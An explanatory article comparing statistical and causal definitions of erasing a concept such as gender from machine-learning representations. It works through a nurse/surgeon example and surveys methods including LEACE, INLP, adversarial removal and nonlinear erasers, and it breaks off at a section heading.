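# Statistical, causal and counterfactual definitions of removing a concept from representations

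## Concept erasure and the question raised by correlated features

Concept erasure edits a machine-learning model's internal representations to remove a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, while keeping the rest of their content. Engineers use it to make automated decisions fairer and to protect sensitive facts in shared data. Researchers also use it to learn which concepts a model relies on. The difficulty is that attributes are correlated. Most surgeons are men, so a vector that identifies somebody as a surgeon is also evidence about that person's gender. Researchers disagree about whether this evidence must also be removed before gender counts as erased.

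### Representations, probes and erasure

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or an X-ray image, in successive layers. Each layer computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a representation (H). People can rarely interpret the individual numbers, so researchers use a probe to find out what they encode. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a known label, such as gender, from the representations of many inputs, and then tested on new inputs. If it predicts well, H contains information about the label, but the model may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limit to the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its score measures only a correlation between H and the label.

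Erasure replaces H with an edited version, H′. An early method finds a direction in the vector space along which the concept varies, and deletes each vector's component along it. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to word embeddings (one fixed vector per word), using a direction computed from gendered pairs such as "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested the edited vectors of the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender association. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of these words correctly classified the original association of 88.9% of the other 4,000, compared with about 98% when using the unedited vectors. After the edit, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

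Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the method mostly hides gender bias. This conclusion assumes a particular definition of removal. Someone using a different definition could conclude that the same vectors no longer encode gender, and that what remains is information about which jobs are similar.

Later methods have stronger guarantees. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the concept better than a constant guess, a condition known as linear guardedness. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also target nonlinear classifiers, and aim to remove only the concept. Their guarantees assume that the content worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. They point out that if it isn't, some of that content may itself reveal the concept, in which case no edit can keep all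 of the content and fully erase the concept.

Such independence is probably rare in practice. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) also use the example of gender and profession. They treat the risk of damaging other concepts as the central tension of erasure, and add that whoever does the editing usually does not know which other concepts are at risk.

### What erasure is for

How much the leftover evidence matters depends on the purpose. One purpose is fairness. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job candidates. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between demographic groups, favouring Black and female candidates, even though every prompt warned against bias. Karvonen and Marks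 then found directions for race and gender in the models' activations and, at each layer, shifted the activation along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case and typically below 1%.

One of Karvonen and Marks's experiments involves a feature correlated with race. They anonymised the résumés and added only a college affiliation, either with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or with Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The affiliation brought bias back, and the edit reduced it again. But a college is also part of a candidate's education, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that it may also signal prestige or region. They judged the edit by interview rates and the model's general performance, which cannot be used to determine whether an employer may still give weight to the college.

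In a privacy example from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays instead of the images so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The representations can also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment that the recipients are not authorised to learn about. Chest tubes are a common treatment for pneumothorax, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a fair guess about whether the patient has one. He, Li and colleagues therefore ask the hospital to limit only what the representations reveal about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already does.

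Erasure is also used to explain models. If a model uses a property, removing that property should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this reasoning in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about where phrases begin did not change word-prediction accuracy, even though a probe could detect phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer.

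Removing too much is a mistake when erasure is used to test whether a model relies on a property. Elazar and colleagues warn that the deleted features may merely correlate with the property, as a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, leading the experimenter to attribute the damage to the wrong property. As a check, they gave the erased label back to the model and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relations between words. They infer that the edit had also removed unrelated features. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, count erasure among the methods that explain a network by intervening on it, so the main concern is whether the intervention changes only the intended property.

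### Information, causes and counterfactuals

The competing definitions of removal use both statistical and causal terms. The main statistical term is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. A perfect report of the result provides one bit of information about it, and an unrelated coin flip provides none. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so occupation provides as many bits about gender as gender does about occupation, and the measure does not show which influences which. Conditional mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known.

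A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with equations that compute every effect from its causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the knob of a gas grill sets the gas level, the gas and igniter together produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. An intervention overrides one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. If someone sets the flame to low directly, the meat comes out rare but the knob doesn't move, because changes pass only in the direction of the arrows. The notation do(Z=z) means setting Z to the value z from outside.

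A counterfactual applies the same operation to a particular case. For example, this piece of meat was well done, but it would have been rare if the flame had been low and the gas, the igniter and the meat had been as they actually were.

The counterfactual is harder to define for people. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies across 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text. When they removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", their simplest classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of biographies. They distinguish this result from what the classifier would have predicted had the person been of the other gender, which they write would require changing all the other factors correlated with gender. That requirement is too broad under the definition of an intervention,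 because only the correlated factors that are *effects* of gender would change. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing which factors those are.

Two attributes can become associated because one causes the other, because they share a common cause (often latent, or unrecorded), or because of selection, where the association arises from how cases enter the data. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. Suppose that flat batteries and broken starters occur independently among all cars. Among the mechanic's cars, a charged battery implies a broken starter, since otherwise the car would have started and the mechanic would not have seen it. Selection can affect biography data in the same way, because only some people have a biography online. De-Arteaga and colleagues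 note that the people in their collection differ demographically from the workforce as a whole.

### A representation with two coordinates

To make the disagreement precise, suppose the concept Z is gender and its correlate W is occupation. Z is +1 for women and −1 for men, and W is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Half the people are women, half are nurses, and Z equals W for 80% of people.

| | Nurse (W = +1) | Surgeon (W = −1) |
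|---|---|---|
| Woman (Z = +1) | 40% | 10% |
| Man (Z = −1) | 10% | 40% |

This makes women 20% of the surgeons, not far from the 14.6% in the test set of De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. The representation H has two coordinates, a = W and b = Z. To erase gender, we delete b, which leaves H′ with only a.

A classifier that sees only a can still guess gender. It answers "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon, and is right 80% of the time. The mutual information between a and Z follows from the table. Each cell contributes its probability times the logarithm (to base 2) of that probability divided by the 25% it would have if gender and occupation were independent:

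I(a; Z) = 0.8 × log₂(0.40/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.10/0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits.

Before the deletion, H carried the full bit of information about gender. The deletion removed about 0.72 bits, and the remaining 0.28 are in a coordinate that encodes only occupation. This raises the question of whether gender is still in the representation.

At least two causal explanations are consistent with the table. In the direct-influence graph, Z → W, gender affects which occupation people enter, for instance through the expectations of parents and employers. Suppose W equals Z for 80% of people and −Z for the rest. Then applying do(Z=+1) to everyone would make 80% of them nurses, and do(Z=−1) would make 20% nurses, so intervening on gender changes coordinate a.

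In the common-cause graph, Z ← U → W, neither attribute affects the other. U might be the directory a record came from, where one directory lists mostly women and mostly nurses and the other mostly men and mostly surgeons. Suppose U takes its two values equally often, and Z and W each match it independently in about 88.7% of records. Then Z and W match each other in 80%, and the table is the same. Under this graph, do(Z=+1) changes nobody's occupation, so half the people remain nurses and a does not change. A probe trained on these records would score the same under either graph, regardless of how powerful it was or how many records it had.

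Published toy cases closely resemble this one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, depict a representation with one coordinate for profession and one for gender. They consider a method successful if it deletes the gender coordinate and leaves the profession coordinate intact. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. One coordinate encodes grammatical number and the other encodes the verb. Deleting the number coordinate leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb determines the number. Removing that information would require deleting the verb too, and Guerner and colleagues take this as a reason to reject zero information as the test of success. The coordinates in their case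 are associated through a common cause, since the preceding text determines both.

In real representations, a correlate seldom accounts for all the information about a concept that remains after erasure. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles from their biographies, then balanced the sample to include equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone gave no clue to gender. Classifiers still identified gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two-coordinate example omits this further information to isolate what occupation alone supplies. There are four possible answers about how to treat that part.

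- If any recoverable information counts, gender is still in H′, because a classifier can guess it from a with 80% accuracy.
- If only features that the concept causes count, deleting b was enough under the common-cause graph but not under the direct-influence graph, where a is an effect of gender.
- If only information beyond a permitted variable counts, and occupation is permitted, the erasure is complete under both graphs, since a adds nothing about gender for someone who already knows the occupation.
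- If the causal path decides, a counts as a remnant of gender only where gender influences occupation and occupation is an unacceptable basis for the decision at hand (a "proxy" variable, as opposed to an acceptable "resolving" one).

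## The view that any recoverable information counts

Under the statistical definition, a representation still contains a concept if anyone can use it to predict the concept better than they could without it, wherever the evidence comes from. Erasure is complete when the edited representation H′ and the concept Z are statistically independent, meaning that their mutual information I(H′; Z) is zero.

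### The argument from recoverability

A model computes its later layers and its output from H′. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on H′ can yield more information about Z than H′ contains. If H′ contains none, neither does the output of any model that takes only H′ as input, however large the model. Nora Belrose and colleagues rely on this argument in *LEACE*, where they hold that a model can use a concept only if its output, and therefore its inputs and hidden states, share information with the concept.

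The resulting guarantee covers models that nobody has trained yet. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, describe a distributor who shares representations with customers and cannot foresee how they will be used. In fairness research, the same reasoning leads to demographic parity, the condition that a classifier gives each group positive decisions at the same rate. If H′ has the same distribution for women and men, every classifier whose only input is H′ satisfies demographic parity.

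The definition also suits privacy, because someone trying to discover a person's gender does not care why a feature is informative. It also requires no causal graph. In the two-coordinate example, both graphs fit the same table, so anyone using a causal definition must justify their choice of graph with evidence beyond the table. The statistical definition gives the same result under both graphs, and an auditor can look for violations using only representations and their concept labels.

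### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Independence is hard to achieve, so many methods are designed only to prevent linear predictors from recovering Z. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. H′ linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is a penalty for poor predictions, and convex losses include the cross-entropy loss used to train logistic regression.

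Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of two conditions that are easy to check:

- The mean of H′ is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every coordinate of H′ has zero covariance with Z.

If all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor does better than one that gives everybody the same score. This is because a linear predictor's average score over a class is its score at the class mean, and since the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that score. If the means differ, putting a small weight on the direction of the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

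LEACE achieves this condition with a single formula:

h′ = h − S⁺ P S (h − E[H]).

Here S whitens the representation, rescaling it so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with Z, and S⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula thus subtracts the part of h that covaries with the concept. For a concept with two values, this is equivalent to finding the best linear estimate of Z from h, then subtracting from each coordinate of h the part that the estimate predicts.

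Of the linear edits that produce zero covariance, this one changes the representation least, as measured by mean squared distance. Zero covariance is a separate requirement for each coordinate, and subtracting the part that the regression predicts is the smallest linear edit that meets it. Because this holds for each coordinate separately, the same edit is also the smallest when some coordinates or directions are weighted more heavily than others. Earlier methods generally used orthogonal projections, which move each vector to the nearest point in a chosen subspace. This is unnecessarily restrictive, because zero covariance determines which directions must be removed but not which subspace the edited vectors occupy.

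The size of the edit matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with a similar method that ignores correlations between features. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69. If they had used only the method that ignores correlations, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

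They also erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their occupation correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, refitting the occupation classifier to the edited vectors raised this difference to 0.158. This can happen because linear guardedness requires equal means for women and men overall, but not within each occupation.

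### What LEACE does to the two-coordinate example

In the example, a (occupation) and b (gender) both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best linear estimate of gender is b itself. LEACE subtracts the part of each coordinate that b linearly predicts, which is 0.6b for the first and b for the second, so (a, b) becomes (a − 0.6b, 0).

| | Share of people | a − 0.6b |
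|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 0.4 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | −1.6 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1.6 |
| Male surgeon | 40% | −0.4 |

The mean is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0 for women and 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0 for men, so the edited representation linearly guards gender. The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for the orthogonal projection that deletes the direction of covariance with gender.

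But the four combinations of gender and occupation have four different values in H′, so a nonlinear classifier can recover gender exactly by treating 0.4 and −1.6 as female and the other two values as male. H′ still carries the full bit of information about gender. Deleting b instead fails the linear test, since women then average 0.6 and men −0.6, but it leaves only 0.28 bits. If independence is the standard, LEACE does worse here than deleting one coordinate, because it mixes b into the coordinate that remains.

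Even the rule "female if the value is positive" is right for 80% of people. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss. Logistic regression trained in the usual way would give the coordinate zero weight and predict a 50% chance that each person is a woman.

Independence is stronger than linear guardedness because it also rules out every nonlinear predictor of Z. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that achieving it without destroying other content is intractable unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. A representation could in principle contain Z in encrypted form, which no feasible probe could read and no feasible edit could find. If the conjecture is right, an edit that satisfies the statistical definition might require causal knowledge, even though the definition itself does not.

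### How much can survive full independence

Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how much of a representation an eraser can keep if it removes all information about the concept. Let Ent(H | Z) be the uncertainty about H, in bits, for someone who already knows Z. Because H′ is computed from H alone, the information it keeps splits into two parts:

I(H′; H) = I(H′; Z) + I(H′; H | Z).

Perfect erasure makes H′ independent of Z, so the first part is zero. The second part equals Ent(H | Z) − Ent(H | H′, Z), so the eraser can keep at most Ent(H | Z) bits. It reaches this maximum when Ent(H | H′, Z) = 0, which means that someone could reconstruct H exactly from H′ and Z.

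Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate this with four points, two in each concept group. If the two groups have the same list of probabilities, the eraser can pair each point in one group with an equally probable point in the other and give both the same new value. They argue that if the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible but must lose more information. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the idea to continuous representations by using a separate invertible map for each group. These maps can also be used to generate counterfactual representations. The method must predict each vector's group to choose a map, and wrong predictions prevent the groups from matching exactly.

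In the two-coordinate example, 80% of each gender work in the occupation typical of that gender and 20% work in the other. The edit gives female nurses and male surgeons the same value because the two groups are equally common within their genders, and it does the same for female surgeons and male nurses. The result is H′ = a × b, which is +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. Because it is +1 for 80% of women and 80% of men, it gives no information about gender. Anyone who also knows the person's gender can reconstruct both a and b. This edit meets both conditions and keeps 0.72 of the original 1.72 bits, the theoretical maximum.

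However, a × b is also +1 for 80% of nurses and 80% of surgeons, so by itself it gives no information about occupation. The theorem concerns only how many bits about H survive, not whether they are the bits meant to be kept.

Editing a alone doesn't help, because any function of a that is independent of gender, even a noisy one, is also independent of occupation. To keep some information about occupation, the edit has to use b and treat women and men differently. For example, it could relabel three eighths of the female nurses as surgeons and three eighths of the male surgeons as nurses, chosen at random. Half of each gender would then have the label "nurse", and the label would be correct for 70% of people.

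In the example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses. If the two groups are the same size, no classifier that satisfies demographic parity can exceed 70% accuracy, whatever the representation or algorithm. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that such a classifier's error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates, which is 0.6 here. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its true and predicted shares of nurses. Since the predicted share is the same for women and men, these two differences add up to at least 0.6, and the average error is at least 30%.

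A partial erasure can keep more information about H. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a result that a representation keeping u bits about H must leak at least u − Ent(H | Z) bits about the concept. Deleting b keeps one bit, the whole of a, so it must leak at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. It leaks exactly that much, so no other edit that keeps a full bit could leak less.

### What nonlinear methods achieve

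Real representations have hundreds of dimensions and unknown distributions, so researchers approximate independence and then test the result with nonlinear probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that across three tasks using BERT, the best earlier methods left probe accuracy for gender or race between 8 and 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. It brought probe accuracy close to chance on all three tasks.

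In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) present a simpler method, LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection that gives the groups matching distributions. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Simai and colleagues instead train an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) produces H′ and another (the decoder) tries to reconstruct H from H′ and the gender label. A penalty discourages dependence between H′ and gender. Their training objective therefore targets both conditions for the best possible erasure.

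The table compares results for BERT's representations of the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5% of the time, and always guessing the most common occupation is right about a third of the time.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions (2025) | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions (2025) | 55.9% | 65.5% |
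| Obliviator, without occupation labels (2026) | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels (2026) | about 56% | about 61% |
| MUtE (2026) | near chance | 70.2% |
| Simai and colleagues' autoencoder (2026) | about 56% | about 74% |

The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues, who tested it alongside their own method. The other teams used different probes, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, at a gender accuracy of about 56%, LEOPARD lowered occupation accuracy by 14.5 percentage points in 2025, while the autoencoder lowered it by about 6 in late 2026. Results vary with the language model. On representations from a LLaMA model, the autoencoder kept occupation accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was about 63%.

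A probe can perform near chance even when the representation is not independent of the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how often an occupation classifier predicts each occupation for women and for men, and added up the differences. Under independence the total would be zero. It was 0.57 for the unedited vectors and 0.29 for the 50-dimensional version, although the gender probe was within a point of chance. For MUtE, Saillenfest reports 0.39. Because these totals are not zero, the representations still contain gender information under this definition.

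### The cost and how its defenders justify it

Anyone who holds this view accepts that erasing a concept also removes useful information correlated with it. To see which information is lost, Simai and colleagues simulated data with three hidden coordinates and a four-valued concept that depended on only one of them. As they strengthened the dependence, a probe's accuracy at predicting the concept from the erased representation stayed near chance (25%). The two independent coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the correlated one became gradually less so. They consider this the desired behaviour, because erasure removes only information that conflicts with independence from the concept.

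Akbari and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that the loss may reflect how a particular model encodes the concept. Given the occupation labels, Obliviator erased gender from the representations of DeepSeek, a more capable model than BERT, with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off is evidence about the dependencies a model has learned, and not necessarily about a link in the real world.

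That is plausible for the biographies, where the correlation is fairly weak. Zhao and Gordon's reasoning extends to many occupations if the base-rate difference is replaced by half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of women and men in each occupation. With the unedited classifier's 0.57 as an estimate of that sum, independence would rule out only occupation accuracies above about 86%, so a better encoding could recover much of the accuracy that the edits lose. But the limit depends only on the population. In the two-coordinate example, the model already encodes gender and occupation separately, and independence still lowers accuracy by at least 30 points.

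The sample used for erasure also has to represent the population where the model will be used. In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues skewed a set of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same proportions as in the nurse and surgeon example. Erasing race destroyed more sentiment information the more they skewed the sample. Erasing a concept using unrepresentative data may therefore remove other useful information because of a correlation that doesn't exist where the model will be used.

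Even researchers who pursue perfect erasure do not recommend it for every purpose. Chowdhury and colleagues write that fair outcomes do not always require complete erasure. Saillenfest warns that losing the information could seriously harm predictions in healthcare or criminal justice, and that a model without access to one attribute may rely on unprotected proxies instead.

Independence also protects privacy less than the argument about adversaries suggests. If a company publishes a × b for each person, someone with no other information learns nothing about gender. But someone who knows that a person is a nurse can work out that person's gender exactly, whereas publishing a alone would tell them nothing new. The example also counts against the claim that a model can use a concept only if its output shares information with that concept. Under the common-cause graph, changing a person's gender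 would flip a × b without changing their occupation, so a × b depends causally on gender even though the two are statistically independent.

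## The view that only features caused by the concept count

Under the causal definition, a concept has been erased if changing it leaves H′ the same, even if a classifier can still predict the concept from H′. Kumar and colleagues call a feature of the representation concept-causal if changing the concept, and the input to match, changes the feature. An erasure succeeds if it removes every concept-causal feature and keeps the features that serve the main task, which is the prediction the model is built to make. In practice, they would tolerate some leftover concept-causal features, but not the loss of task features that merely correlate with the concept.

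In the two-coordinate example, deleting b succeeds under the common-cause graph, where changing gender does not change a. LEACE's output, a − 0.6b, fails because it rises from 0.4 to 1.6 when a nurse's gender changes from female to male. Under linear guardedness, LEACE succeeds and deleting b fails.

### Why a probe picks up the correlate

Many erasers train a probe to predict the concept, then treat whatever features the probe uses as the concept and remove them. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use features that are only correlated with the concept, even when they don't improve its accuracy. Their setting favours the probe because the representation divides cleanly into task features and concept-causal features, and a linear rule using only the concept-causal features classifies every example correctly.

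The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which separate two classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. This distance is the margin, and the nearest examples are the margin points. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if training continues indefinitely.

If the direction of a probe that uses only b is tilted towards a by a small angle θ, the contribution of b at each margin point shrinks by a factor of cos θ, a loss of roughly θ²/2. The contribution of a grows in proportion to θ, which is much larger for small angles. The tilt therefore moves the boundary away from every margin point, as long as a points to the correct gender for all of them. The other examples start farther from the boundary, and a small enough tilt keeps them farther away than the margin points. The tilted probe has a larger margin, so training favours it.

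The condition on the margin points is easy to meet when the two attributes are correlated. If b varies in strength from person to person, the most weakly gendered vectors in a sample will probably belong to female nurses and male surgeons, because they make up 80% of the people. As a simple example, suppose b is ±1 for everyone in the sample with the typical job for their gender and ±2 for everyone else. A probe that uses only b has a margin of 1, while the max-margin probe uses a + 2b and has a margin of 3/√5 ≈ 1.34.

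When the concept has a single feature, the condition is also necessary. In the original example, b is exactly ±1 for everyone, so female surgeons and male nurses are margin points too. The max-margin probe uses b alone because a indicates the wrong gender for them. But few people train max-margin probes. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights averages its loss over the whole sample, and it gives some weight to a even in this example, because a indicates the correct gender for 80% of people.

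### How iterative nullspace projection goes wrong

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), one of the standard erasers when Kumar and colleagues wrote. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then deletes each vector's component along the classifier's direction, so that the classifier gives every vector the same score. It then trains another classifier on the result, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value. On word embeddings, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, though a small neural network still reached 85%.

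If the classifier's direction is slanted, the deletion is slanted as well. This is what one round does to the sample above:

| | Before (a, b) | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Male nurse | (1, −2) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

After the edit, the first coordinate is 0.8a − 0.4b. An occupation classifier that uses only this coordinate did not depend on gender before the edit, but now it does. A female nurse with a strongly gendered vector, say b = 3, would have a first coordinate of −0.4, and the classifier would label her a surgeon.

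Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round causes this mixing whenever the probe uses both kinds of feature. Later rounds cannot undo it, because a projection has no inverse. If the probe uses only task features, which they consider very unlikely, the first round damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. They also prove that each round shortens the vectors, as long as the new classifier's direction is not a combination of earlier ones and the vectors have some component along it. Enough rounds can reduce every vector to zero, as a second projection along the one remaining direction would in the table.

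### How adversarial removal goes wrong

Adversarial removal trains an encoder, a task classifier and a concept probe together. It trains the encoder to help the task classifier and make the probe fail. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that the probe's accuracy can drop to chance during training while a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same representations, does substantially better. They warned against relying on the method.

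Kumar and colleagues explain why training can favor an encoder that keeps the concept. In their setup, a linear encoder reduces the representation to a single number, which both the task classifier and the probe use. Suppose this time that b is ±1 for everyone, and that a is ±1 for people with the typical job for their gender and ±2 for the rest. An encoder that outputs a has a margin of 1 for predicting occupation. An encoder that outputs (2a + b)/√5 gives every nurse 1.34 and every surgeon −1.34, so its margin is 1.34. A linear probe guesses gender with 80% accuracy from either output, so its accuracy gives no reason to choose the first encoder. Yet the second encoder uses gender, since changing a female nurse's b to −1 lowers her output from 1.34 to 0.45.

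They prove more generally that such a mixed encoder exists whenever the concept's features predict the correct task label at the margin points of the clean task classifier. Under further assumptions about how strongly the features predict the two labels, the mixed encoder is also better than the clean one on the combined objective, so training that started from the clean encoder would move away from it.

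### Experiments with classifiers that ignore the concept

The theorems assume separable features and max-margin training, so Kumar and colleagues also tested both methods on networks trained in the ordinary way. They used one artificial dataset and three real ones.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain number words? | Length of the text |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words, such as "no" and "never" |
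| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |

They made several versions of each dataset with different correlations between the two labels, measured as the share of examples in which the labels agree. A value of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.8 matches the nurses and surgeons.

Their main test of INLP starts from a clean classifier, one that ignores the concept. They trained it on examples with a single value of the concept, such as only tweets by women. Removing the concept should not affect this classifier. But on Synthetic-Text, INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, which is chance, and did so faster at higher correlations. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%.

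Stopping early avoids the collapse but makes the mixing visible. In Synthetic-Text, the concept is text length, which can be changed directly by adding or removing ten copies of the word "pad" to see how far the classifier's predicted probability moves. At a correlation of 0.8, task accuracy first dropped in the seventh round, which is a natural moment to stop. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had initially ignored length.

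The task classifier stayed frozen in these tests, which is harsh because most users would retrain it on the edited vectors. Retraining it after every round helped but didn't solve the problem. With retraining, the prediction moved by about 10 points when accuracy first dropped, and accuracy still eventually fell by more than 20% at correlations above 0.8.

Nobody can change an author's gender by editing a tweet, so for the real datasets they devised a substitute, the spuriousness score. It uses only the examples that go against the correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses, and compares a classifier's accuracy on them with a clean classifier's:

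score = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|.

If the clean classifier is right about 90% of these examples and the other classifier about 60%, the score is 0.33. On Synthetic-Text, where both measures are available, the score's correlation with the effect of direct intervention was 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30% were. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because the p-value of 0.04 reported with the 0.83 corresponds to about six data points, all from artificial text. General damage to a classifier can also raise the score, even if the classifier doesn't use the concept. In the example above, a classifier that guessed by flipping a coin would score 0.44.

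By this measure, adversarial removal reduced MultiNLI classifiers' use of negation words without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. When Kumar and colleagues applied the method to a clean MultiNLI classifier, it made the classifier use negation. The MultiNLI probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level of the correlation. Perfectly removing the concept-causal features would still leave it there, because the task features alone predict the concept that well. For the same reason, Kumar and colleagues doubt the inference that Elazar and Goldberg drew from their new classifiers, which may have relied on a feature that the task classifier never used.

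### False positives in amnesic probing

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues erased a property with INLP and took a drop in performance as evidence that the model had used that property. The experiments with clean classifiers contradict that inference. Those classifiers did not use the concept, but INLP still lowered their accuracy, so a researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that they relied on it.

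Their two controls catch only some of these errors. A correlate that matters for the task passes the comparison with random directions, because deleting the correlate harms performance more than deleting random directions does. Giving the erased label back can reveal more. If INLP had removed both gender and occupation, an occupation classifier given the gender label could recover to 80% accuracy but not to its original 100%, and the shortfall would show that INLP had removed more than gender. This shortfall shrinks as the correlation between gender and occupation approaches perfect.

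In some of Elazar and colleagues' tests, INLP deleted nearly all the dimensions in BERT's vectors. To erase dependency labels, it deleted 738 of 768, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions instead lowered accuracy to 12.3%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three grammatical properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them. They then replaced INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which deletes directions computed from the class averages. With both methods, targeted deletion did more damage than random deletion for every property, and giving the labels back restored accuracy to about 97%.

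| Dependency labels erased with | Word accuracy after erasure | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The estimated importance of dependency labels thus falls from about 85 percentage points to between 7 and 15. Most of the original effect probably came from damage to information other than the labels. These controls cannot rule out that the better methods also removed some correlates of the labels.

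### Which later erasers inherit the problem

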